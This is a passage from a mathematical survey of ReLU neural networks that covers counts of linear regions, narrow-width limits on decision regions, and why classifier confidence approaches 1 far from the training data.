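goes up and down between 0 and 1 four times as t runs from 0 to 4. Applied to both inputs, it lays the 16 unit squares of a 4 × 4 grid on top of one another. The second layer stretches the resulting square back to the size of the grid and folds it again, so that 256 small squares of the original input space now coincide. The last layer cuts the folded square with eight lines. Lines in general position (no two parallel, no three through one point) divide a plane into 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions, which is 37 for n = 8. Unfolding repeats these 37 regions in all 256 squares and gives 9,472 regions. A single layer of 24 units can only draw 24 lines, and they make at most 1 + 24 + 276 = 301 regions.

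The general bound for d inputs has the same form. If every hidden layer has at least d units, the network can have at least

⌊n₁/d⌋ᵈ ⋯ ⌊n_{L−1}/d⌋ᵈ · (C(n_L, 0) + C(n_L, 1) + … + C(n_L, d))

regions, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of n. The factors in front count the folds, and the sum in brackets, a formula that Zaslavsky published in 1975, counts the regions that n_L hyperplanes can make in d dimensions. For fixed d, the bound grows exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width.

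Serra and colleagues found a construction that gets one more fold per input from the same units, so each of the first two layers contributes a factor of 25 rather than the original construction's 16. They also proved an upper bound, which in the example means that a layer can cut each existing region with at most eight lines, and therefore into at most 37 parts. The true maximum for this network lies between the values in the third and fourth rows of the table.

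| Two inputs and 24 units | Number of regions |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer, maximum | 301 |
| Three hidden layers, construction of Montúfar and colleagues | 9,472 |
| Three hidden layers, construction of Serra and colleagues | 23,125 |
| Three hidden layers, upper bound (37³) | 50,653 |
| All conceivable activation patterns (2²⁴) | 16,777,216 |

These numbers overstate what the deep network can do. Its 177 weights and biases determine the affine formulas on all 9,472 regions, so those formulas cannot be set independently, and most of the regions are folded copies of one another. Montúfar and colleagues describe such functions as complicated but rigid, and suggest that the rigidity may help deep networks to generalise.

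Depth can even reduce the maximum number of regions. Serra and colleagues prove that if a network has at least as many inputs as hidden units, one layer allows more regions than several layers of equal width with the same total number of units. With 784 pixels and 22 units in one layer, all 2²² activation patterns can occur, which makes about 4.2 million regions. With two layers of 11 units, their upper bound is about 2.4 million. The maximum falls because units that are off discard information. Where the whole first layer is off, its output is constant, so the second layer cannot divide that region further. Where only three first-layer units are on, the output varies in at most three dimensions, which limits how many pieces the second layer can create there. For the same reason, a narrow layer lowers the maximum more near the input than near the output.

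### Regions in random and trained networks

A network reaches these maxima only with carefully chosen weights. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) asked how many regions a network has with ordinary weights, starting with the random weights it has before training. They proved that the expected number of regions along a line segment is roughly proportional to the segment's length times the number of units. How the units are arranged in layers hardly affects this number, provided the layers aren't too narrow for the network's depth.

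With standard initialisation, the layers don't multiply the number of regions because each unit adds only a roughly constant number. A unit makes a new boundary wherever the input to its ReLU crosses zero. Along a line, that input is a piecewise-linear function of position, and standard initialisation keeps its typical slope moderate. It therefore can't swing repeatedly across a large range within a short distance, so it crosses a randomly placed threshold only a few times. This argument doesn't apply to the sawtooth, because its slope doubles in every layer and all of its thresholds are exactly where they must be to form the next tent.

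Hanin and Rolnick then trained fully connected networks on MNIST, 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, and counted the regions exactly along lines through the origin and a training image. They sampled 100 lines in each of six runs. At random initialization, the number of regions was very close to the number of units. It fell slightly early in training, rose again later, and stayed within a small factor of its starting value over 20 epochs (passes through the training data). The networks reached test accuracies of 95 to 98%, so they learned the task without gaining many more regions.

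They also counted the regions of a network with three hidden layers of 64 units, within a square on the plane through three training images (a 0, a 1 and a 2). They found about 40,000, which is close to the number of units squared. On a plane, this network acts like one with two inputs, for which the construction of Montúfar and colleagues gives more than two billion regions. A single layer with the same 192 units can make up to 18,529 regions on the whole plane, so depth gave the trained network about twice as many in the square.

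The proof covers only random weights. Much of it carries over to training, but the number of regions could still grow if training made the units' slopes very steep or concentrated their biases. The experiments used only small networks and one easy task. Even so, most of the sawtooth's teeth vanished when Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases. Montúfar and colleagues had pointed out that a network keeps all its regions if the change in its weights is small enough, because each region has some volume. Networks with very many regions therefore occupy a part of the space of possible weights, but it is probably tiny, and nothing in ordinary training leads there.

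The maximum number of regions is a poor guide to what a trained network computes. Counting the regions a network has may be more informative. Serra and colleagues did this for networks trained on MNIST with two hidden layers and 22 units in total, using ten networks for each way of dividing the units between the layers. Among networks with at least four units in each layer, the number of regions was related to accuracy. When one layer had fewer than four units, a network could have many regions and still classify badly. They call this initial evidence, and the networks are too small for it to be much more than that.

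### Why nobody counts the regions of a large network

Serra and colleagues got their counts from a mixed-integer program, a system of linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Each unit has one such variable, which indicates whether the unit is on, and the solver lists all the combinations that some input can produce. The number of combinations may double with every unit, and Stargalla and colleagues show that no method is likely to avoid this difficulty in general.

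Counting the linear regions of a network with one hidden layer means counting the regions of an arrangement of hyperplanes. Zaslavsky's sum gives the number if the hyperplanes are in general position. Otherwise, counting is #P-hard under all six definitions of a linear region, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

Even with only two hidden layers, it is NP-hard to decide whether a network's function has more than one affine piece. The proof turns a logical formula with n true-or-false variables into a network with n inputs, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The last hidden unit computes the ReLU of a small positive constant minus several penalties. One penalty grows as the inputs move away from 0 and 1, and each clause of the formula adds another when it is false. The constant exceeds the penalties only near a 0/1 point that makes the whole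 formula true. The function has a small bump at each such point, and if there are none, it is zero everywhere and has a single piece. A fast way to tell these cases apart would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether any such formula can be made true.

A variant with three hidden layers has either one piece or at least 2ⁿ + 1, so even a very rough estimate of the number is NP-hard. (The results for two and three layers count the pieces of the function. If we count activation patterns instead, a network has more than one whenever its first layer has a nonzero weight, and how hard it is to estimate their number is an open question.) The same construction shows that it is hard to decide whether two networks with two hidden layers compute the same function, and exact verification is hard for a closely related reason.

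Hardness results describe the worst case, and researchers have kept improving the algorithms that enumerate regions in networks of moderate size. Several of these algorithms, including Gaines and Bi's, start in one region and cross its faces into neighbouring regions until they have visited them all. Stargalla and colleagues suggest that the modest region counts in trained networks might allow faster algorithms, but nobody has proved this yet.

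### Universal approximation stops at a boundary

The universal approximation theorem is the best-known result about what networks can represent. Let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded set K, such as the cube [0, 1]ᵈ, and let ε be any positive number. Then there is a network g with one hidden layer such that |f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in K. Cybenko proved this in 1989 for units with an S-shaped activation function. The theorem also holds for ReLU networks because ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and then stays there, so two ReLUs can replace each S-shaped unit.

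The theorem gives no limit on the width. For deep networks, *Error bounds for deep ReLU networks using the Kolmogorov–Arnold superposition theorem* (2019) builds on an explicit rate that Yarotsky proved in 2018. A very deep ReLU network with W weights can approximate any continuous function on [0, 1]ᵈ with an error of order ω(W^(−2/d)), where ω(r) is the most the function changes between two points within distance r of each other. For 784-pixel images and a function of bounded slope, halving this error bound takes 2³⁹² times as many weights, a factor of about 10¹¹⁸. The bound has to cover every continuous function. Image classifiers work with far fewer weights, so their success must depend on some special structure in the task, which universal approximation doesn't describe.

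The condition that K is bounded matters more for behaviour far from the data. The 2019 paper extends Yarotsky's rate from the unit cube to [0, M]ᵈ for any M, but we have to choose M before the network because no single network works for every M. With one input, a ReLU network has finitely many pieces, so it is a straight line after its last bend. The sine function keeps oscillating between −1 and 1, so any straight line eventually differs from it by at least 1. No ReLU network of any size can therefore approximate sine over the whole number line with a smaller worst-case error than the constant function 0.

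Yarotsky's approximation of x² fails in the same way. All the sawtooth functions are zero outside the interval from 0 to 1, so fₘ(x) = x there. At x = 10 it returns 10 instead of 100, and adding more layers doesn't change this.

A good fit on a bounded set doesn't determine which straight line the network follows outside it. If we add c·ReLU(x − 1) to a network, its output on [0, 1] stays the same for every c, while its slope beyond the last bend changes by c. With more inputs, we can likewise change the outgoing weights of any unit that is off throughout the training data without changing the network's output on that data. Two networks can therefore give the same output for every image in a data set and at every point between those images, but assign different classes to almost all points far away.

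## Whether a class can occupy a bounded region

The classes a network assigns far from its data depend on the shape of its decision regions. Several classes may share one linear region, and one class's decision region can combine parts of many linear regions. Unlike a linear region, a decision region can therefore have dents, holes or several separate pieces.

At least one class always has an unbounded decision region, because the K decision regions together cover the whole input space, which is unbounded. Every ray eventually stays in a single class (or in a permanent tie). Once the ray enters its last linear region, all logits are affine functions of distance along the ray, so any two of them change order at most once more.

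The other classes might still have bounded decision regions. If a class's data lie in a bounded set, such as images of the digit 3 with pixel values between 0 and 1, we might want its region to be bounded too. The network would have to surround that region with other classes, and some networks are too narrow to do this.

### Three units can enclose a class in the plane, two cannot

Consider a two-class classifier with two inputs and the logit gap

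f(x, y) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) − ReLU(−x − y).

The first class wins where f is positive. The numbers x, y and −x − y add to zero, so at every point except the origin, at least one of them is positive. Moving away from the origin in any direction therefore lowers f at a constant rate until it becomes negative. The three units' boundary lines divide the plane into six wedges. Where x and y are both positive, the first class wins if x + y < 1. Where x is the only positive number of the three, it wins if x < 1. The pieces from all six wedges form a hexagon with corners (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, −1), and the second class wins everywhere outside it. In d dimensions, d + 1 units are enough, one for each coordinate and one for minus their sum.

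With two units, the gap is c + v₁ReLU(s) + v₂ReLU(t), where s and t are affine functions of the input. If their weight vectors are parallel, moving perpendicular to those vectors changes neither s nor t, so every point lies on a line along which the gap is constant. Otherwise, s and t can serve as coordinates for the plane. From a point where s is negative or zero, we can lower s forever without changing t or the gap. If t is negative or zero, we can lower t in the same way. From a point where both are positive, we can follow a straight line along which the gap is constant. This line either stays in the region where both are positive forever or reaches a point where s or t is zero, and from there we can lower that coordinate forever. Every point therefore lies on an unbounded path of constant gap, so neither class can have a bounded region.

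### Depth cannot replace the missing width

Hanin and Sellke (2017), in *Approximating Continuous Functions by ReLU Nets of Minimal Width*, use the same idea for networks with any number of hidden layers and at most d units in each. We can assume every hidden layer has exactly d units and an invertible weight matrix, because we can add idle units to narrower layers and then make the matrices invertible with an arbitrarily small change to the weights.

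Suppose that at some input a unit in layer k is off, while all units in earlier layers are on. Lowering that unit's input, however far, does not change the output. The earlier layers are affine and invertible around this point, so lowering it traces a straight path in the input space. The path either goes on forever or reaches a point where a unit in an earlier layer switches off. If a unit switches off, we repeat the argument with that unit, and since there are finitely many layers, we eventually find an endless path. If all units are on, the network is affine, and with two or more input dimensions we can follow a line of constant output either forever or until a unit switches off.

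This limits approximation even on a bounded set. Hanin and Sellke give the example of the squared distance from the centre of the unit cube, which rises from 0 at the centre to ¼ on the surface of the ball of radius ½ around it. A narrow network's output is constant along some path from the centre to that surface, so the network returns the same number at two points where the correct values are 0 and ¼. Its error is at least ⅛ at one of them. The constant function ⅛ has a worst-case error of ⅛ inside the ball, so a narrow network of any depth has a worst-case error there at least as large as that of a constant.

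Adding one unit per layer removes the limit. With width d + 1, a deep enough network can approximate any continuous single-output function on the cube. In Hanin and Sellke's construction, d units carry the input forward and the extra unit holds a running value. Each layer replaces that value with the maximum or minimum of it and an affine function of the input. For m outputs, Hanin and Sellke prove that the minimum width is between d + 1 and d + m.

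Other papers prove related theorems, which are easy to confuse because their hypotheses and conclusions differ slightly. *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators* (Johnson, 2018) studies level sets, the sets of inputs on which a function has a given value. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder, 2018) covers classifiers with several classes. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein, 2018) examines whether a decision region is connected, meaning that any two of its points can be joined by a path inside it. *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements* (Grigsby and Lindsey, 2020) reproves the ReLU result for a single output and adds a limit on the number of bounded pieces.

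| Theorem | Widths, for d inputs | Activation function | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanin and Sellke | Hidden layers at most d | ReLU | Some continuous function on the cube is out of reach of uniform approximation |
| Johnson | Hidden layers at most d, with d ≥ 2 | Uniformly continuous, and a uniform limit of one-to-one functions (includes ReLU) | No approximation of a function that has a level set with a bounded component |
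| Beise and colleagues | All layers at most d, including the output | ReLU, or continuous and strictly monotonic | Every connected piece of every decision region is unbounded |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Hidden layers at most d and never widening; weight matrices of full rank | Continuous, strictly increasing, and taking all real values (leaky ReLU, but not ReLU) | Every decision region is connected |
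| Grigsby and Lindsey | Hidden layers at most d, with d ≥ 2; one output | ReLU | For any threshold, the inputs above it, below it and exactly at it each form an empty or unbounded set |

The theorem of Beise and colleagues needs its condition on the output layer because, without it, even a classifier with no hidden layer can confine a class to a bounded region. For example, if a classifier with two inputs and four classes has the logits 0, x − 1, y − 1 and −x − y − 1, the first class wins only inside the triangle with corners (1, 1), (1, −2) and (−2, 1). The condition holds for 784 pixels and ten classes.

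All five theorems also assume that each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. Skip connections, which pass a layer's input on to later layers, remove the limit. Hanin and Sellke point out that skip connections let us replace a wide hidden layer with a series of width-one layers, one for each unit, that each read the original input and add their contribution to the output. *ResNet with one-neuron hidden layers is a Universal Approximator* (2018) proves that residual networks, which many image classifiers use, are universal approximators even when each hidden layer has only one neuron.

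Changing the activation function helps much less. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (2026) extends the lower bound of d + 1 to every continuous monotonic activation function.

### Unbounded regions can still be disconnected

The theorem of Nguyen and colleagues excludes ReLU for a good reason, since they also give a ReLU network with two inputs and two units in every layer that has a disconnected decision region. With a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(y), its first class wins where

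a + b − 1 < 3·ReLU(b − a − 3).

If x is negative, then a = 0, and the network predicts the first class for y below 1 or above 4 and the second class in the strip between. The two parts of the first class's region don't meet anywhere else, and both are unbounded, as the theorem of Beise and colleagues requires.

A single hidden layer of d + 1 units can enclose a class in d-dimensional input space, but Grigsby and Lindsey prove that a decision region has at most one bounded piece, unless the threshold equals the function's value at a corner or on a flat part. In the plane, the boundary lines of three units form at most one triangle. The winning class's logit gap is affine between corners, so within a bounded piece it is largest at a corner. Two bounded pieces would therefore each contain a corner of the triangle, and along the edge joining those corners the gap would have to fall below zero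 and rise again, which an affine function can't do.

More layers can multiply the bounded pieces, just as they multiply linear regions. The eight-unit folding layer from the previous section lays 16 squares on top of one another. If three units in a second layer enclose a small hexagon inside the folded square, the class occupies 16 separate pieces of the original plane. *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proves that deep networks can produce exponentially more connected pieces than shallow ones.

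### What training finds

Johnson trained two networks on a cluster of points in the plane with a ring of the other class around it. The network with six hidden layers of two units each gave the cluster a region with a neck that led out through the ring and beyond the edge of the picture. The extra layers made the neck narrower but couldn't close it. The other network, with a single hidden layer of three units, easily formed a closed boundary around the cluster.

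Beise and colleagues ran a larger version with two concentric spheres, each represented by ten million training points. They used networks with 2, 3, 8 or 20 inputs, 1, 2 or 10 hidden layers, and a width of d or d + 1, and trained each of the 24 combinations 100 times. None of the 1,200 networks of width d classified all test points correctly. Some of the wider networks did, but with 8 and 20 inputs, all 100 attempts failed in some settings. So the extra unit makes an enclosure possible, but training may not produce one.

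In practice, a neck may not reduce accuracy. *Constructive Universal Approximation and Finite Sample Memorization by Narrow Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) reports results showing that width d is enough to approximate any function with one output and at least two inputs, if we measure the average error over a bounded set instead of the largest error. The neck can be so thin that it adds very little to the average. Over the whole space, however, thinness doesn't help, because the set where a narrow ReLU network without skip connections is positive has either zero or infinite volume, as the 2018 paper on one-neuron residual networks also proves. *Bounding Global and Local Compression Error of Signal Parameterizations* (2026) recounts that the minimum width for the average error over the whole space is again d + 1.

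A network may not need a bounded decision region to fit a finite data set. Beise and colleagues also trained networks on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (clothing) and EMNIST (handwritten letters), and reached 100% training accuracy at widths far below the number of pixels. All decision regions of these networks are unbounded.

If a network's first layer has fewer units than there are inputs, every class region is unbounded, because some directions in the input space have no effect on any hidden unit. Nguyen and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 200 leaky ReLU units on MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels. Whatever weights training finds, at least 784 − 200 = 584 independent directions have no effect on the hidden units. Each training image therefore lies in a flat space of at least 584 dimensions on which all ten logits, and hence the confidence, are exactly constant.

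Nguyen and colleagues focused more on whether a class's region is connected. They made a data set by rotating a single image of the digit 1. One class contained rotations of up to 5° either way, and the other contained rotations of 15° to 20° either way, so the second class had two separate parts. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 784 leaky ReLU units to zero training error. By their theorem, the second class's region had to be connected, and they found a path between the class's two parts. The path ran through a slightly altered image of the first class, and the network predicted the second class with high confidence at 10,000 sampled points on each of the path's two straight segments. They concluded that networks should be wider than their input, because a narrow network must create such paths, which an attacker could exploit.

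Although extra width permits separate regions, trained networks may still have connected ones. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) looked for paths between points that ImageNet classifiers assign to the same class, and always found one that stayed inside the class. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) checked the straight lines between all correctly classified test images of ships. It found that 89% of the lines stayed entirely in the ship class, and that chains of such lines connected every pair of images. These experiments show that the sampled images of a class lie in one connected piece. They don't rule out other pieces that contain none of those images, and they don't show whether the piece is bounded.

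Tests for holes don't settle this either. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) tests whether a loop inside a class's region bounds a surface that also stays inside the region. In the plane, a region that surrounds another class fails this test, because a loop around the enclosed class bounds no such surface. In three or more dimensions, the surface can pass around an enclosed ball, so a region can pass the test and still surround another class.

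*Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions* (2022) computed the decision boundaries of small, untrained networks with random weights and one output, using 50 networks for each architecture. Among networks with one hidden layer, 8.1% of those with two inputs had at least one bounded boundary component, compared with 0.05% of those with four. In deeper networks, bounded components also became rarer as the number of inputs grew. An enclosed class is therefore unusual before training, even in networks wide enough to have one, so training would usually have to create it.

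## Why confidence rises along a ray away from the data

Hein and colleagues proved that for almost every input x (all but a set of zero volume), the classifier's confidence at αx tends to 1 as α grows. The result holds if, in every linear region, where f(z) = Vz + a, no two rows of V are equal. It is stronger than the fact that every ray eventually stays in one class's decision region or in a permanent tie, which would allow confidence to stay barely above 1/K.

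### The proof

As α increases from 0, the point αx passes through one linear region after another. Each region is convex, so the point can't return to a region it has left. There are finitely many regions, so from some scale α₀ onwards the point stays in one outer region.

Let V and a be the matrix and vector of that outer region, and let vₖ be row k of V. For α ≥ α₀, the logit of class k is

fₖ(αx) = α(vₖ·x) + aₖ,

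which is a straight line in α with slope vₖ·x. Suppose class w has a larger slope than every other class. Its gap to another class j is then αmⱼ + δⱼ, where mⱼ = (v_w − vⱼ)·x is positive and δⱼ = a_w − aⱼ may have either sign. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(f_w) gives

p_w = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−αmⱼ − δⱼ)),

with one term in the sum for each competing class. Every term tends to 0 as α grows, so p_w tends to 1.

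Classes j and k tie in slope when (vⱼ − vₖ)·x = 0. If their rows differ, as the premise requires, this equation describes a hyperplane through the origin, which has zero volume. There are finitely many regions and pairs of classes, so all the ties together still have zero volume.

The same argument works for a ray x₀ + αu that starts at a training image x₀ instead of the origin, with the direction u replacing x in the slopes. Some directions are exceptions, and they can form a large space, as in the previous section's network with 784 inputs and only 200 hidden units. But a randomly chosen direction has zero probability of lying in that space.

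### Finding the winner by removing the biases

The slopes can be computed without following the ray. For positive α, ReLU(αt) = α·ReLU(t), so multiplying the input by α has the same effect as dividing every bias by α and then multiplying the output by α. As α grows, the divided biases tend to zero, so the slope, which is the limit of fₖ(αx)/α, equals the logit of class k at x in a copy of the network with all biases set to zero.

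Evaluating the bias-free copy once at x therefore gives the slopes of all K logits. Far along the ray, the original network predicts the class with the highest bias-free logit, even if it predicts another class at x. Its confidence tends to 1 exactly when this highest logit is unique. Equal rows among the other classes don't affect this limit.

If several classes share the highest slope, the gaps between their logits stop changing, and the confidence tends to the largest value in the softmax of their offsets aₖ. For two tied classes whose offsets differ by 2, it tends to 0.881. The confidence tends to its minimum of 1/K only if all K slopes are the same and all K offsets are the same.

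### How far is far enough

The proof also tells us how large α must be. Let m be the smallest of the slopes mⱼ, and δ the smallest of the offsets δⱼ. Each of the K − 1 terms in the sum is at most exp(−αm − δ), so the confidence is at least 1 − ε if

(K − 1)·exp(−αm − δ) ≤ ε/(1 − ε).

Solving for α gives

α ≥ [ln((K − 1)(1 − ε)/ε) − δ] / m,

provided that α is also at least α₀. For ten classes, a confidence of 99.9%, m = 0.5 and δ = 0, the logarithm is ln 8,991 ≈ 9.10, so a scale of about 18 is enough. The table changes one of these numbers at a time.

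| Setting | Sufficient scale α |
|---|---|
| K = 10, ε = 0.001, m = 0.5, δ = 0 | 18.2 |
| Confidence of 99.99% (ε = 0.0001) | 22.8 |
| 1,000 classes | 27.6 |
| δ = −5 | 28.2 |
| m = 0.05 | 182 |

The distance needed to reach a target confidence depends much more on the slope than on the number of classes or the target itself, which enter only through a logarithm. The theorem guarantees high confidence at some distance along almost every ray, but it sets no lower limit on the slope and no upper limit on α₀, so that distance could be just outside the data or extremely far away.

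No single distance guarantees high confidence on all rays, because m shrinks to zero as the direction approaches a tie. In an outer region where two classes share a decision boundary that runs to infinity and all other classes score far lower, the gap between the two classes equals the length of v₁ − v₂ times the distance from the boundary. Confidence is therefore below 99.9% at any point closer to the boundary than 6.9 divided by that length, however far the point is from the origin. This uncertain strip has a constant width, so it covers a smaller range of angles farther out. Rays that aren't parallel to the boundary, which are almost all of them, eventually leave the strip, and confidence along them approaches 100%.

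*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) shows such strips in its plots for small classifiers trained on two interlocking half-moons. Far from the data, the uncertainty is constant over large areas but still changes steeply along the decision boundaries.

### Testing the premise on the tent network

The tent network from the first section has the logits g(x) and 0, where

g(x) = 10·ReLU(x + 1) − 20·ReLU(x) + 10·ReLU(x − 1).

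In both outer regions g is constant, so both rows of V are zero and the premise fails.

If the weight −20 is changed to −19.9, the slopes to the right of 1 no longer cancel, and the gap there becomes 0.1x. Inside [−1, 1], the gap changes by at most 0.1, which moves the probabilities by at most 0.025.

| x | Gap with −20 | Confidence | Gap with −19.9 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
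| 0 | 10 | 0.99995 | 10 | 0.99995 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.9933 | 5.05 | 0.9936 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.99995 |

At x = 100 the altered network is exactly as confident as at the peak of the tent. By the scale formula with K = 2 and m = 0.1, its confidence reaches 99.9% at x ≈ 69. If we change the weight to −20.1 instead, the gap on the right is −0.1x, and the network becomes just as confident of the other class. Data between −1 and 1 would hardly distinguish the three networks.

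All three units are off on the left, so their outgoing weights have no effect there, and small changes to the first layer only shift the points at which the units switch on. A small output bias c would change the gap to c, but the gap would still be constant. For c = 0.01, the confidence is 0.5025 no matter how far left the input moves.

A ReLU network can therefore represent low confidence at infinity in two ways. On the right of the tent, it relies on an exact cancellation, which almost any change in the weights destroys. A classifier with 784 inputs and ten classes would need 9 × 784 = 7,056 exact equalities between entries of V to make all its rows equal by cancellation. On the left, confidence stays low as long as the units are off, which is true for a whole range of weights.

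### Is the premise mild?

Hein and colleagues call their premise very weak. They find it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate it, unless its output is constant anyway, and they point out that a violation only affects inputs in that region. This argument is convincing for violations caused by cancellation. Constant output deserves more attention, however, because it is common among the regions, even though the regions where it occurs make up little of the volume.

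If a network's first layer has no more units than the input has dimensions, and the layer's weight vectors are linearly independent, then the equation W₁u = (−1, …, −1) has a solution u. Far enough in the direction of u, every first-layer unit is off, so the output is constant. The same is true of all nearby directions, so there is a full-dimensional outer region in which every row of V is zero, and the premise, taken literally, is false for every such network.

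Usually only a tiny cone of directions leads there, though. If a layer's weights are random, independent and as likely to be positive as negative, moving in a given direction eventually turns off all n units of that layer with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ. This bound is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ for a layer of 200 units, but one in eight for a layer of three. So in wide networks with random weights, the premise fails for only a negligible share of directions. Training makes the weights depend on one another, and no theorem here establishes how that affects this share.

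The half-moon experiments of Ulmer and Cinà give a rough idea of how common constant regions are in one small trained network. V had at least one zero entry at about 6.3% of the points they plotted, all in a single outer region. In a constant region every entry of V is zero, so at most about 6.3% of the points could have been in one. Ulmer and Cinà expected violations to be rare in ReLU networks, apart from those caused by decision boundaries parallel to an axis.

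They also left open whether similar results hold for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The bias-free argument for the confidence theorem works for GELU too. GELU(αt)/α tends to ReLU(t) as α grows, so the slopes of a GELU network's logits at infinity equal those of a bias-free ReLU network with the same weights. If a single logit has the highest slope, the confidence tends to 1.

Trained GELU networks seem to behave this way. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained 15 of them, each with one input and one hidden layer, to reproduce x² between −3 and 3. Fourteen grew linearly on both sides of the training interval. In the other, every first-layer weight ended up positive, so its output levelled off on the left, as the tent network's does.

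### Scaling only some of the inputs

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so αx soon stops being a valid image as α grows. Hein and colleagues say that their theorem does not directly apply to bounded inputs. But some inputs, such as time and many sensor readings, have no natural upper limit, and often only one of these inputs moves away from the data.

Ulmer and Cinà therefore scaled a single input and held the others fixed. Only one column of V now matters, because the slope of each logit is the entry in that column times the input's value. If no two entries in the column are equal, one class wins and its confidence tends to 1. (They also require V to have no zero entries, but a single zero in the column would not change this conclusion.)

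Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, predict a patient's disease stage from a brain scan and a date. In their example, a patient has scans and scores from 2005 to 2008 and wants a prediction for a new scan in 2025. The scan is ordinary, but the date is 17 years after the patient's last data. Hoffmann and Klein extend the theorem to this case by treating the unscaled inputs, here the scan, as part of the first layer's bias, which reduces the problem to the original theorem.

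However, the corollary's premise is too weak. It assumes only that the rows of V differ somewhere, but they must differ in the columns of the scaled inputs. For example, two logits could be t + s and t − s, where t is time and s summarises the scan. Their rows, (1, 1) and (1, −1), differ, but the gap between the logits is 2s at every t, so confidence never rises as t grows. In a trained network, the rows are unlikely to match exactly in the scaled columns unless units that are off cause it, so the warning about distant dates still applies.

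### Why temperature scaling and rejection don't remove the limit

The best-known correction for overconfident networks is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2017. It divides all logits by a positive number T before applying softmax. A user chooses T after training so that the probabilities fit held-out labelled examples. With T above 1, the gaps between logits shrink and confidence falls, but the predicted classes stay the same.

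Along a ray, the gap αmⱼ + δⱼ becomes (αmⱼ + δⱼ)/T, which still grows without limit. The scale formula becomes

α ≥ [T·ln((K − 1)(1 − ε)/ε) − δ] / m.

In the example with ten classes, T = 2 doubles the sufficient scale from 18.2 to 36.4, and T = 100 raises it to about 1,821. Confidence still approaches 1 along the ray for any finite T. A large T would also lower the classifier's confidence on ordinary inputs.

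In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) tested temperature scaling on noise images multiplied by 2,000, and the average confidence was still between 98.4% and 100%. In one of their toy problems, the network with temperature scaling was underconfident on the training data and overconfident far from it.

A rejection threshold, which makes a classifier decline to answer when its confidence is below, say, 0.95, fails for a similar reason. Far enough along almost every ray, confidence exceeds any given threshold below 1, so the classifier accepts inputs it should refuse.

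Hein and colleagues also conclude that no technique operating on the classifier's output can identify these inputs as out-of-distribution. This is too strong if the technique can use the logits. The gaps between logits grow without limit, so we could reject any input whose gaps exceed the largest ones in a validation set, and this rule would reject inputs far enough along almost every ray. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a model of how single cells respond to interventions, uses the same growth in its theory. It places a probability density on a network's features, and that density tends to zero along almost every ray if the rows of V are linearly independent.

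But an upper limit on the gaps only works beyond some distance, because a gap that grows toward infinity can pass through values that are normal for the data. The altered tent network has the logits 10 and 0 both at x = 0, the peak of the tent, and at x = 100, so any rule that uses only the logits must treat these two inputs alike.

### Two other problems with confidence

Miscalibration is a mismatch between confidence and accuracy on ordinary test data. A classifier is well calibrated if about 80% of its predictions with a confidence near 0.8 are correct, about 90% of those near 0.9, and so on. These percentages are averages over the distribution that produced the data, so inputs that almost never occur barely affect them. The original and altered tent networks would be almost equally well calibrated on data between −1 and 1, although they disagree completely at x = 100. Temperature scaling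 can improve calibration, but that improvement is not evidence about confidence far from the data.

An adversarial example is a correctly classified input with a small change that makes the classifier predict the wrong class. Adversarial examples depend on how near the decision boundary is and how steeply the gaps change around the data. An attacker has to search for the right change, since most random changes of the same size don't alter the prediction. Far along a ray, an input often has no correct class, and no search is needed because almost any direction leads to high confidence. The theorem would still hold if every adversarial example near the training data were removed, because it depends only on the outer regions.

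### How soon the logits become straight lines

A ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, so it eventually becomes affine along any ray, but this need not happen near the data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that the slope of the learned function approaches a constant along any direction from the origin, and that a distance of order 1/ε is enough to bring the slope within ε of that constant. Their result applies to networks with one hidden layer, trained with squared loss in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealisation in which the layer is infinitely wide and gradient descent takes infinitely small steps.

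This doesn't follow from counting regions, because the idealised network is infinitely wide and has no last bend. Xu and colleagues also trained finite networks of various depths and widths and fitted straight lines to their predictions outside the training range. The lines explained over 99% of the variance in every case, so the learned functions were nearly straight almost as soon as the inputs left that range. If classifier logits also straighten this early, the scale formula is a good approximation well before α₀. However, their theorem covers squared loss, and most classifiers are trained with cross-entropy.

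Straight-line extrapolation is correct if the true function is also straight along rays. The trained networks failed on quadratic functions, cosines and square roots outside the training range, but did well on linear functions when the training data surrounded the origin in all directions. The errors were much larger when one input was constant in training or some inputs had only one sign. Handwritten-digit images have both problems, because the corner pixels are always black and pixel values are never negative.

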